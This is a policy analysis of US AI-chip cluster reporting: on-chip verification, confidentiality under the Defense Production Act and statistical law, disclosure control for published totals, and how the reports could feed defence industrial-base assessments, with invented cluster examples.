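Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also lists useful checks that governments could introduce in about a year. In these studies, "near-term" refers only to how soon the engineering could be ready. The United States still has no chip registry because no agency has ordered companies to supply the entries.

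### Whether on-chip checks create a back door

Ball objects that a chip that inspects its own computations for the government would be, at the least, a legally required security vulnerability and, at worst, a way for the government to watch all AI computing. He points to the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks, at least partly through the access that the law requires for police wiretaps. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, saying that its chips should have no kill switches or back doors because hackers would find them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

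Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not require this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group overstates the clause by calling it a prohibition. The clause stops the government from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it would not stop a company from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

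The reply is still convincing for location checks, because a timed exchange reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it is computing. The checks do create some risk, since the software needs access to the chip's secret key and a badly written version could expose it. Ball was writing about something much more intrusive, and his objection is a strong one against the guarantee processor, which would see everything entering and leaving an AI chip. That would make it a very valuable target for spies, and its designers would have to get the security right on millions of chips that they could not easily recall.

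Another limitation of location tracking is that a chip's location means little unless officials also know who uses the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Officials should still want to know about chips that have left Singapore.

### Cooperative and hostile owners

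For an American owner that intends to obey the law, the cheap checks are enough. BIS could check the arithmetic in every report, compare the totals with suppliers' records once a year and ask for a few months of hourly meter readings. Random inspections of some sites would give owners a reason to report carefully. On-chip location would add almost nothing, because the owner of the Ohio campus does not conceal the site's address. Even a dishonest company would find it hard to hide 10,000 chips for long, because its technicians, landlord, utility and tenants would all know something. A protected way for employees to report false filings might catch more fraud than additional satellite monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective for a wide range of claims.

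A smuggler abroad may forge the sales records and rent an ordinary warehouse. Officials then need serial numbers tracked from the factory onwards, location checks to produce leads, and inspectors who can arrive at short notice. They also need the host country's permission to enter, which technology can't replace.

Checking a hostile government's report is even harder, since the government may control the utility and the customs office as well as the data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how the United States and China might check each other's compliance if they had agreed to limit AI but did not trust each other. Its plan for locating chips combines supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, intelligence gathering, power monitoring, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", in which one side demands to see a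 suspicious site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. No American company would accept such access for an industrial survey, and BIS has no reason to ask for it.

Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, even against a government, if tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. A state laboratory can open a chip and rewire it under a microscope, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The more serious danger is that a government alters the design before production, because every chip would then have the same hidden flaw and comparing chips with one another would not reveal it.

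## Protecting the reports and deciding what to publish

If BIS collected and checked reports from every large American cluster, it would hold the best available guide to where the country's AI computing is, what it depends on and how it will grow. Rival companies and foreign intelligence services would want that information. Others, including electricity customers who may have to pay for new power lines, have good reasons to want part of it published.

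### What a full set of reports gives away

A single report may reveal little new information. The example campus's neighbours know its address, its utility knows its power use, and an analyst with satellite images can estimate its size. A full set of reports is more sensitive because it allows comparisons. If 40 sites report, the combined file might show that five of them hold half the country's capacity and that two of those five share a substation, which no owner could work out from its own records.

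In 2021 a Texas man pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. An attacker can find a data centre without a government file, but would have much more trouble ranking all of them by importance without one. In the Defense Production Act, the U.S. Congress told the government to encourage the "geographic dispersal of industrial facilities" so that fewer of them would be clustered where an enemy could attack them. To pursue that policy, officials need a map of where capacity is concentrated, which an enemy would also want.

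Competitors would care more about plans and customers. If AI developer B's share of the example cluster fell from 70% to 30% over two quarters, a rival cloud company would know that B was probably moving and could make it an offer. An official could also profit from the reports, for instance by betting on gas prices before a large site opened. Section 710(f) of the Act makes it a crime for officials to use confidential information to speculate on a commodity exchange. It does not mention shares, so trading in the owner's stock would fall under general insider-trading law.

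### How the Defense Production Act protects survey answers

Under section 705(d), the government may not publish or disclose survey information if the President deems it confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. Anyone who wilfully violates this restriction faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Companies don't have to ask, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deems every survey answer confidential under its regulation, 15 CFR 702.3. In the 2015 rule that created this regulation, BIS distinguished this meaning of "confidential" from the classification level of the same name, so a person doesn't need a security clearance to read a survey answer.

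The President can lift the protection by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, now holds this power by delegation. Section 705(d) does not require the Under Secretary to warn the company first. Under this test, the Under Secretary would find it hard to justify releasing figures just to help a state hold down electricity bills, but easier to justify telling a utility which campuses to reconnect first after an attack.

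Section 705(d) restricts disclosure but not use. BIS could use a report to judge how vulnerable a site is, and the clause does not stop its export-control staff from following up on chips that vanished between two reports. Congress did not specify whether passing a report to another agency counts as disclosure. BIS does many of its studies at the request of the Pentagon or other agencies, so a final rule should name the agencies that may read individual reports and the purposes they may use them for. BIS also needs to be careful about what it promises, because a notice posted with its surveys describes forecasts as "for aggregate, statistical purposes". An expansion plan is a forecast, and using one to scrutinise a single campus would be hard to reconcile with that notice.

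Owners can't protect themselves by giving only a total when BIS has asked for details, because BIS treats that answer as inadequate. A private nondisclosure agreement doesn't excuse a company from answering either, so the owner in the example would have to name AI developer B even if their contract promised secrecy. BIS would then hold some of B's secrets even though B had filed nothing.

The 2024 proposal left a small gap in this protection. BIS promised in its explanation to keep all information confidential under § 702.3 (Federal Register), but that section covers answers to a survey. A quarterly notice that a company sends before BIS has asked it anything is not obviously an answer. The company could close the gap by asking for confidential treatment in the notice. A larger problem is that the secrecy clause might expire with the rest of section 705 if Congress doesn't renew it by 11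 December. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, would still bar federal employees from revealing trade secrets.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). If someone requested a cluster report, BIS would probably refuse under the Act's third exemption, which covers records that another law keeps secret. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*, that other law must leave the agency "no discretion on the issue", set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matter.

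Section 705(d) probably passes, because it covers a particular type of information and makes secrecy the default once a company asks for it. A requester could argue that it gives the President too much discretion over what to deem confidential and when to release it. Courts do not seem to have settled the question. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Reports* show that Commerce relied on section 705(d) four times in fiscal year 2025, but do not mark it as a law that a court has accepted.

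The secrecy clause for export licences is better established. Agencies used it 74 times in the same year, and the U.S. Department of Justice lists several court rulings in its favour, the latest from April 2026. A licence application for 50,000 chips in Malaysia therefore has stronger legal protection than a survey answer about the same number in Ohio. The monthly reports that suppliers file instead of applying for a licence might not get the same protection, because the department describes the clause as covering information about licence applications.

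BIS could also withhold most cluster data under FOIA's fourth exemption, which protects confidential commercial information. This would normally include tenants' names and expansion plans. A new cluster-reporting law could avoid the argument over section 705(d) by citing the third exemption explicitly, as secrecy clauses enacted since 2009 must do to qualify.

### The stricter law for energy statistics

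The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 would cover EIA's national survey. According to the U.S. Code (2022), this law applies when an agency collects information under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency may then use the answers only to describe or analyse groups, without identifying the members. The law bars the use of identifiable answers for regulation or law enforcement, and their release under FOIA.

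If an owner truthfully tells EIA about a hall that BIS doesn't know about, EIA can't pass the answer to BIS, even if the hall is full of smuggled chips. A defence planner could use a regional total to judge whether AI computing is outgrowing the local grid, but could not use the individual forms to decide which campuses to guard. EIA may, however, give an answer to law enforcement to prosecute the owner for lying on the form. An owner with something to hide is therefore safer telling EIA the truth, which helps make the statistics accurate.

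| | BIS survey under the DPA | EIA survey under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Use for security work on one site | Allowed | Barred |
| Use for enforcement | Section 705(d) does not bar it | Barred, except for false answers |
| Release in the national interest | The Under Secretary may allow it | No comparable exception |
| Maximum penalty for a leak | $10,000 and one year in prison | $250,000 and five years in prison |

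The second penalty comes from FindLaw's *Confidential information protection*. These protections apply only if EIA makes the pledge and designates the data as exclusively statistical. If EIA left out the pledge, other agencies might be able to get the answers under older energy laws, so the wording of the pledge on the final form will matter as much as the questions.

BIS could still benefit from the survey, because the law lets an agency appoint outsiders, including staff from other government bodies, to do statistical work under its control. A BIS economist could in principle work at EIA and produce a table of capacity by region, but could not take a list of sites back to BIS.

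### Storing and sharing the reports

BIS acknowledged in 2024 that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it. Yet it proposed that companies send their quarterly notices to a shared email address. A notice that a company will acquire a very large cluster within six months could move share prices, and one mailbox would hold every company's notices. BIS normally runs its surveys on an electronic system and could have used it for the notices too. Emails would then be needed only to alert BIS to new filings.

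The simplest protection is to collect less. Owners can keep the diagrams of substations and cables, along with the serial numbers, so that BIS has no copies to lose. But BIS then couldn't search the diagrams quickly in an emergency, so it might still want a few of these facts for the largest sites.

BIS could split the data it does hold across three databases. The first would contain names and addresses under a site code, the second the chips and power, and the third the tenants and expansion plans. Few people would have access to all three. This would protect the plans fairly well but do less to hide the sites, because someone who stole only the second database would see an entry for 50,000 B200s drawing 119 MW and might recognise the campus from satellite estimates.

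Access logs deal with a different danger, a staff member who copies every report. They are of little use if nobody reads them until after a leak, so the system should respond to unusual access as it happens. If a reviewer responsible for five owners starts opening the other 35 reports in one afternoon, the system should block that reviewer and alert a supervisor. It should also require two people to approve any export of the full set.

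Classification makes the most sense for the combined file. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something sensitive that the separate facts do not. BIS could keep each company's report unclassified and classify the national ranking, especially the part that shows shared substations and pipelines. Classifying the individual reports too would make them harder to steal, but most grid operators and state officials couldn't read them because few have clearances.

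Deletion dates also require a compromise, because old tenant lists and chip orders soon lose their value to BIS but can still embarrass a company, while old expansion plans remain useful for forecasting. After five years, say, BIS could delete names and exact addresses and keep each project's region, size and dates. The National Archives would have to approve the schedule.

### The case for publishing

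Much of the pressure to publish comes from people worried about their electricity bills. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that the bill would require EIA to publish information on existing and proposed data centres. Operators would have to disclose each facility's owners, its energy and water use, the supply costs that could be passed on to other utility customers, and any nondisclosure agreements between its owners and public officials. Operators that fail to report could be fined up to $1 million a day.

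Senator Elizabeth Warren's office similarly argues that the public needs mandatory data to check whether technology companies pay their fair share of utility costs. Neither argument requires publishing a chip inventory. A county deciding on the example campus needs to know that the campus has contracted for 170 MW and how much water it will use, but not whether its chips are B200s.

Grid operators can't use national totals to plan for sudden changes in data centres' demand. They need site-level data, which owners can give them in confidence. *Information Is Power*, a paper by Maksimov for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an incident in Virginia in which voltage fluctuations led 60 data centres to switch to their own generators. The grid suddenly had too much electricity, and operators had to cut power plants' output quickly. Demand from a training run can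 also jump or drop in less than a second.

Independent researchers have a stronger claim to public data, because their job includes checking what companies and officials say. A 2024 study cited by Maksimov found that only one of 13 major operators, Google, published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Maksimov also writes that after the 1973 oil embargo many Americans doubted that the shortage was real, partly because the government depended on figures the oil industry supplied voluntarily. Congress responded by creating the agencies that became EIA. For the same reason, people might doubt a computing or power shortage if the government kept all cluster data secret.

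Companies reply that the details are proprietary. They may also answer less fully if they expect their answers to be published. Congress accepted a version of this concern in the 2018 law, when it found that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete.

Both sides are right about different fields in the reports. The government could publish each large site's owner, municipality, contracted power and water use, most of which local officials need anyway. It should withhold substations, backup fuel, tenants, network details and chip orders. Publishing contracted power would show that the example campus could power roughly 70,000 B200s, but not how many it has. Maksimov suggests that EIA anonymise and aggregate its data before release, which is a reasonable compromise for chip counts.

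Researchers who need individual answers could apply for supervised access. EIA already accepts applications through a portal that the federal statistical agencies share (Federal Register). Before researchers can work with the data at EIA's Washington headquarters, their institution must sign an agreement and each team member must complete confidentiality training, according to PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data* (2025).

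### When a total identifies one company

A total can identify a respondent even without names. The 2018 law treats data as identifiable if a reader could reasonably infer the respondent's identity "by either direct or indirect means". In this invented example, a different company owns each site, and the first site is the example cluster.

| Region | B200s at each site | Total | Safe on its own? |
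|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | 50,000; 4,000; 2,000 | 56,000 | No |
| South | 30,000; 25,000; 20,000; 15,000 | 90,000 | Yes |
| West | 24,000; 18,000; 12,000 | 54,000 | Yes |
| National | All ten sites | 200,000 | Yes |

The owner of the 4,000-chip site in the Midwest can subtract its own chips from the regional total and conclude that the example cluster has at most 52,000, which is only 4% too high. Statistical agencies often withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's figure to within, say, 10%. The South's total passes this test easily, because the second-largest owner there would get 65,000 for a site that has 30,000.

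If BIS left the Midwest blank but published the other three totals, anyone could subtract the South and West from the national figure and get the Midwest's 56,000 chips. BIS would therefore have to hide a second region or merge two. If it merged the Midwest and West, the combined total would be 110,000 chips, and the second-largest owner could work out only that the example cluster has at most 86,000.

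BIS also has to test totals by company. If one company owned the three largest sites in the South, the owner of the fourth could subtract its own 15,000 chips from the regional total and learn that its competitor had exactly 75,000. Comparing totals over time can also expose a company's figures. If the combined Midwest and West total rose from 110,000 to 130,000 in a quarter when only the example owner had opened a new hall, the increase would reveal the size of that hall. Publishing annual figures after a delay would reveal less.

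Other agencies' releases can undo these protections. If a utility published the example campus's full load, a reader could estimate that the campus has about 50,000 B200s. BIS would therefore need to check its tables against public permits and utility filings before releasing them. With only about 15 companies reporting, it could probably publish a national total and figures for two or three large regions, but hardly any state totals.

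## Turning reports into assessments of security and defence production

An industrial base assessment combines many cluster reports, each describing one company's hardware, to answer a question about the whole industry, such as whether the armed forces could get enough AI computing in a war. BIS has run surveys for these assessments for more than 35 years, and its 2023 study of the chip industry is a good guide to how BIS might assess clusters.

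### How BIS makes an assessment

Most assessments begin with a request from another agency, often the Pentagon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the usual steps in *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 application to renew its paperwork approval. BIS drafts a questionnaire, tests it with outside experts and a few companies, and sends it to the industry. BIS usually asks for three years of past data and one year of forecasts. The final report follows 12 to 18 months after the request, and BIS publishes only aggregate results.

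That is slow for AI. If quarterly sales of AI computing power keep doubling every nine months, they will grow 2.5- to 4-fold while BIS prepares its report. In 2024 BIS wanted to use the quarterly filings for "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry" (Federal Register), which would have kept the figures current but probably required more staff. BIS puts the annual cost of its survey work at $576,876, which covers four employees working on up to three assessments at once.

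The application also lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the studies BIS has conducted, presumably the one that used the January 2024 survey.

### The precedent in semiconductors

Congress ordered the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) in the defence bill for fiscal year 2021 and listed 12 topics for it to cover. In October 2022, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to about 200 organisations that design, make or distribute chips in the United States. The 194 responses covered about 95% of the revenue of American chip providers and 63% of global chip sales. The bureau finished collecting answers in May 2023 and published the report that December, 33 months after it first asked the public for comments.

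BIS had to avoid double counting, as it would if a cluster's owner, operator and tenant all reported the same cluster. When Nvidia sells a chip, part of the price goes to the Taiwanese manufacturer that made it, so adding both companies' revenue would count that part twice. BIS therefore left contract manufacturers out of its total for chip sales. It also used the public accounts of large chip companies worldwide, because it could not survey companies with no American operations.

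The main finding depended on whether BIS measured company revenue or the location of production. Companies with headquarters in the United States earned 53% of the world's chip revenue, but only 12% of the manufacturing of circuits on silicon wafers took place in the country, and less than 2% of the final assembly, testing and packaging. BIS estimated that 85% of the chips American companies sold were packaged in Taiwan, China, South Korea or Malaysia. It recommended subsidies for domestic packaging plants, with a focus on automation, because the work needs a lot of labour and has moved to low-wage countries. A cluster study could make a similar mistake by counting every chip that American companies own, including those in Malaysia, when the Pentagon wants to know which chips would still be available if undersea cables failed.

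A survey is also limited to what respondents know. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a second survey, on older types of chips from China, in response to the first study. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found that 44% of the 97 companies using older types of chips could not tell whether their products contained any from Chinese-owned factories. Another 38% said they did, and 17% said they did not. Cluster owners know how many B200s they have, but many would struggle to say who made the small chips inside their switches and power supplies. BIS asked the companies how confident they were in their answers, and it could do the same in a cluster survey.

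### Which fields answer which question

The Pentagon and other agencies would probably want answers to five questions about clusters.

| Question | Fields needed from owners |
|---|---|
| How much capacity exists, and who controls it? | Chip model, number and status; owner, operator and main tenants |
| Could defence users get enough in a crisis? | Chips cleared for classified work; time needed to free chips from other customers |
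| What could disable many chips at once? | Substation, grid, pipeline and backup fuel; makers of chips and network equipment |
| Who could train a model of a given size? | Peak speed in each number format, network, links between sites, utilisation |
| Does planned growth need help? | Stage of each project, contracted power, parts on order and delivery dates |

An inventory of chips, power and expansion plans would supply most of these fields, but not the ones for defence users in a crisis. Military users can't move secret work to just any idle B200. Carroll (2026), a Space Force major and CSET fellow, explains in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* that classified work has to run in dedicated, government-controlled data centres staffed only by US citizens, which rules out nearly all commercial clusters. Some companies build separate facilities for this work. Konkel (2026) reports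 in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* that Amazon's cloud business launched one for defence contractors in June. The form should therefore record how many chips at each site are cleared for classified work, and at what level.

The government also has to estimate how much computing it would need, because owners can't tell it that. This year's war with Iran provides some evidence. SCSP, a think tank on technology and security, reports that use of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system peaked at 20 billion tokens a day, or about 231,000 a second. A B200 running a 70-billion-parameter model can write at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. With each chip serving one user at a time, about 4,100 B200s could handle the peak load, less than a tenth of the example cluster. Serving many users at once would reduce that number considerably, while a larger model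 or a busy hour would increase it. SCSP expects a war with China to require far more computing than the Pentagon now plans for, and training new models during a war would require more still.

Some failures would also take effect much faster than others. If a blockade stopped chip exports from Taiwan, the B200s already in Ohio would keep working. At a 5% annual failure rate and with no spares, the example cluster would still have about 90% of its chips after two years. Losing a substation could stop the whole campus within seconds, or within days if the campus has backup generators. An assessment should not combine these risks into one score, because dependence on Taiwan mainly threatens growth, while a shared substation threatens existing capacity.

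Hardware data will also miss some failures. *Data Centers at Risk* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) treats the outage at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025 as a warning about transformers, copper and other scarce materials. The outage disrupted banks, logistics and government work, but the cause appeared to be a software fault, which an inventory of transformers would not have predicted.

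### An assessment of four clusters

Suppose the Pentagon asks BIS whether defence users could still get 25,000 B200s, including 10,000 cleared for secret work, if a major grid failed for five days. Four invented clusters make up the whole industry. The Ohio site is the example cluster, and its owner, company A, also owns the Texas site.

| Site | Owner | Grid | B200s | Cleared for secret work | Backup fuel |
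|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | A | PJM | 50,000 | 0 | 2 days |
| Virginia | C | PJM | 40,000 | 8,000 | 1 day |
| Texas | A | Texas | 60,000 | 4,000 | 1 day |
| Oregon | D | Western | 30,000 | 0 | 1 day |
| Total | | | 180,000 | 12,000 | |

The total capacity is 180,000 chips, with a peak 16-bit performance of 4.1 × 10²⁰ OP/s. No site has more than a third of the chips, but company A owns 110,000 of them, or 61%. If AI developer B rents 35,000 chips in Ohio and 45,000 in Texas, it uses 44% of the country's capacity without owning any of it. Half the chips are on PJM's grid.

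Now suppose PJM's grid fails in Ohio and Virginia, and nobody can deliver more diesel. Assume too that every owner has agreed to give defence users up to 20% of its working chips in an emergency, and that the cleared chips count towards that share.

| | Before the failure | Day 2 | Days 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with power | 180,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 |
| Chips available to defence | 36,000 | 28,000 | 18,000 |
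| Of these, cleared for secret work | 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

On day 2 the Pentagon can still get more than the 25,000 chips it asked for, but it is 6,000 short for secret work because most of the chips cleared for it are in Virginia, where fuel runs out first. From day 3 the Pentagon is also 7,000 chips short overall.

These shortages need different remedies. Raising the owners' share from 20% to 28% would provide 25,000 chips from day 3 onwards, but would not clear any more chips for secret work. To get more cleared chips, the government could pay company D to convert 6,000 of its chips in Oregon before a crisis. At least 10,000 cleared chips would then remain if any one of the three grids failed. Converting 6,000 chips in Ohio instead would raise the national total to the same 18,000, but would leave only 4,000 once Ohio's fuel ran out. To recommend Oregon over Ohio, BIS would need to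 know each site's grid and fuel supply.

The failure would also slow the retraining of military models. At 20% of peak, the 8,000 cleared chips in Virginia could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, while the 4,000 in Texas would take more than six.

An analyst can use the same data to work out who could train a very large model. At 20% of peak, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 43 days in Texas, 51 in Ohio, 64 in Virginia and 86 in Oregon, so all three owners could do it within a quarter. No single site could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations within a year. Company A could do so in about 234 days by using Texas and Ohio together, if the link between them were good enough and the split reduced efficiency only slightly, but an analyst who had only the site totals would conclude that nobody could.

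The largest simplification is the assumption that all of PJM would lose power for five days, which is very unlikely. A smaller failure could still affect both sites, and an attack is also possible. Fortune (2026) quotes the retired general David Deptula, who noted that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the start of the war and warned that a shortage of computing capacity "could be catastrophic". A real assessment would test failures of several sizes and estimate the likelihood of each.

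### Whether priority orders can reach cloud services

Under title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. It used this power in 2022 to get ingredients to makers of infant formula. Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that the government could also use this power to buy AI chips ahead of commercial customers.

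Dodge writes that the President must first find that the chips are scarce and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. However, the Act requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, and the Pentagon routinely places ordinary priority orders without them.

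Priority orders can probably reach cloud services as well. The Act gives priority to "contracts or orders", and its related power to allocate supplies covers "materials, services, and facilities". BIS's rules for priority orders, in part 700 of Title 15, also include services. Company A sells computing time, so it would normally have to accept a priority order for 10,000 B200s and delay AI developer B's work if necessary. The Act would also protect company A if B sued over the delay. No court appears to have ruled on a priority order for cloud computing, and a provider could argue that it needs more notice or cannot fill the order.

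The power is weaker against a company that uses all its chips itself. Under the same rules, a supplier may refuse a priority order for something it supplies only to itself and has not sold in the past two years. An AI developer with its own cluster might therefore be able to refuse to rent it to the Pentagon, even though it has the right hardware. Cluster reports would help the government find these cases in advance, because they show which owners rent computing to others.

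A priority order also takes chips from other customers without creating new capacity. Dodge acknowledges that government purchases could displace important private uses. If company A's other customers include hospitals and power companies, officials would want to know that before choosing which work to interrupt. If Congress lets the Act lapse on 11 December, the government will lose the power to place new priority orders.

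### Agreements for emergency access

Agreements could settle many of these problems before a crisis. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud providers and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". As of 5 December 2026, no signed agreement of this kind appears to be public.

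The Pentagon has ordinary contracts with many of the same companies. Google announced one worth up to $200 million that gives the department access to its AI chips and its infrastructure across the contiguous United States. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the full amount would rent a cluster the size of the example for about eight weeks. But Google describes the contract as access to its services and does not mention any right to displace other customers. In May 2026 the Pentagon made further deals to run companies' AI on its classified networks, which DW describes as agreements for "lawful operational use". The department also plans to open its $9 billion cloud contract to more than the four largest providers, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*. More suppliers would help in a crisis only if they had spare chips or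 had agreed to free some.

Carroll and SCSP both want to copy the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft for military emergencies and get government business in peacetime. SCSP would have the Pentagon inspect and certify commercial data centres in advance, so they could switch to classified work in a war. Carroll would rely on software to keep secret data separate on shared machines. Carroll also argues that stockpiling chips in military data centres would waste money between crises and push up prices for everyone else.

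Carroll's cost argument is strong, since a chip loses much of its value within a few years even if nobody uses it. The security argument is weaker. Carroll points out that Google already protects sensitive government data with software controls, but those data are unclassified, and a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to get war plans. Carroll concedes that software controls are not foolproof and recommends more research. Until that research succeeds, certifying some separate halls in peacetime is probably safer, even though it costs more.

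There is also a civilian plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), for computing resources that the government could call on in national crises. It came after companies and laboratories had shared their machines for research during the COVID-19 pandemic. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes the reserve's pilot office as an effort "to envision a pathway" to rapid access, which suggests the reserve is still some way from operating.

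If both schemes went ahead, a company could promise the same chips to each. Company A might offer 10,000 chips to the Pentagon and 10,000 to the civilian reserve, but be able to free only 10,000 within two days. Neither agency would notice unless the two compared their agreements. A field for emergency commitments in the cluster report would reveal this, and officials could hold an unannounced drill once a year to check whether the chips become available on time.

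### Help for planned growth

If an assessment finds that the country will have too little capacity, the government can help pay for more. Under title III of the Defense Production Act, it can buy goods or promise to buy them to build up an industry that the national defence needs. According to Dodge, in 2024 Congress had to approve any action above $50 million unless the President waived the limit, as presidents often did. Congress put $588 million into the fund for such purchases that year.

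At an assumed $30,000 each, that sum would buy about 19,600 B200s, well under half the number in the example cluster, and leave nothing for buildings or power. It could do more good if the shortage were in a cheaper component. Suppose the expansion plans show that owners have 100,000 B200s on order but can't switch them on until transformers arrive. Buying more chips would then only add to the number waiting for power. A promise to buy transformers from a new factory might cost far less and let owners switch on all 100,000 chips sooner.

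Other projects may need land or permits more than money. The Air Force is offering land on its bases for private AI data centres, and according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, bidders in regulated electricity markets must show how local utilities will support the project. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes faster permits, help with supply chains and finance for power plants in places that could hold clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, the companies would have to protect their sites against attacks by foreign states. At the example cluster's full-load power per chip, a five-gigawatt zone could run about 2.1 million B200s. That would greatly increase national capacity but could also put a large share of that capacity on one grid, so the government should check regional figures before choosing a site.

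### What hardware data cannot show

Even with a perfect set of reports, BIS would not know whether the chips are being used to train a language model, search for new drugs or answer customers' questions. It would know that AI developer B is a tenant, but not which people and companies use B's models or how capable those models are.

Some people therefore think that counting chips misleads policymakers. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on most public tests. An official who had assumed in 2023 that matching GPT-4 would always require a training run as large as GPT-4's would have overlooked DeepSeek. The efficiency gain is close to what one would expect if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the estimate that Rahman uses.

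This uncertainty grows quickly in forecasts. If methods become three times as efficient each year, in three years developers could match one of today's models with 1/27 of the computing. The figure would be 1/8 if efficiency doubled each year and 1/64 if it quadrupled. Even if BIS counted every chip in the country to within 2%, its estimate of the computing needed to build a given model could still be off by a factor of several, and so it could misjudge who will be able to build one.

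The best argument for counting chips is that the alternatives are harder to measure. An inspector can count servers and check serial numbers, but nobody can measure an unpublished training method or a research team's skill that way. Chips also take months to make and install, so a count is unlikely to be badly out of date after a few weeks. Good methods tend to spread as researchers publish them, change jobs or study rivals' models. When two companies use the same methods, the one with ten times as many chips can train larger models and serve more users.

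The objection hardly affects the four-cluster assessment, because a better algorithm would not restore power to Virginia or clear chips for secret work, although it might reduce the number of chips the Pentagon needs below 25,000. The objection is much more serious if officials use chip counts to decide which company or country is ahead in AI. BIS should therefore report what the hardware can do, for example that company A could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 234 days. The government has to test the resulting model to find out how good it is, and the AI Action Plan gives much of that work to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
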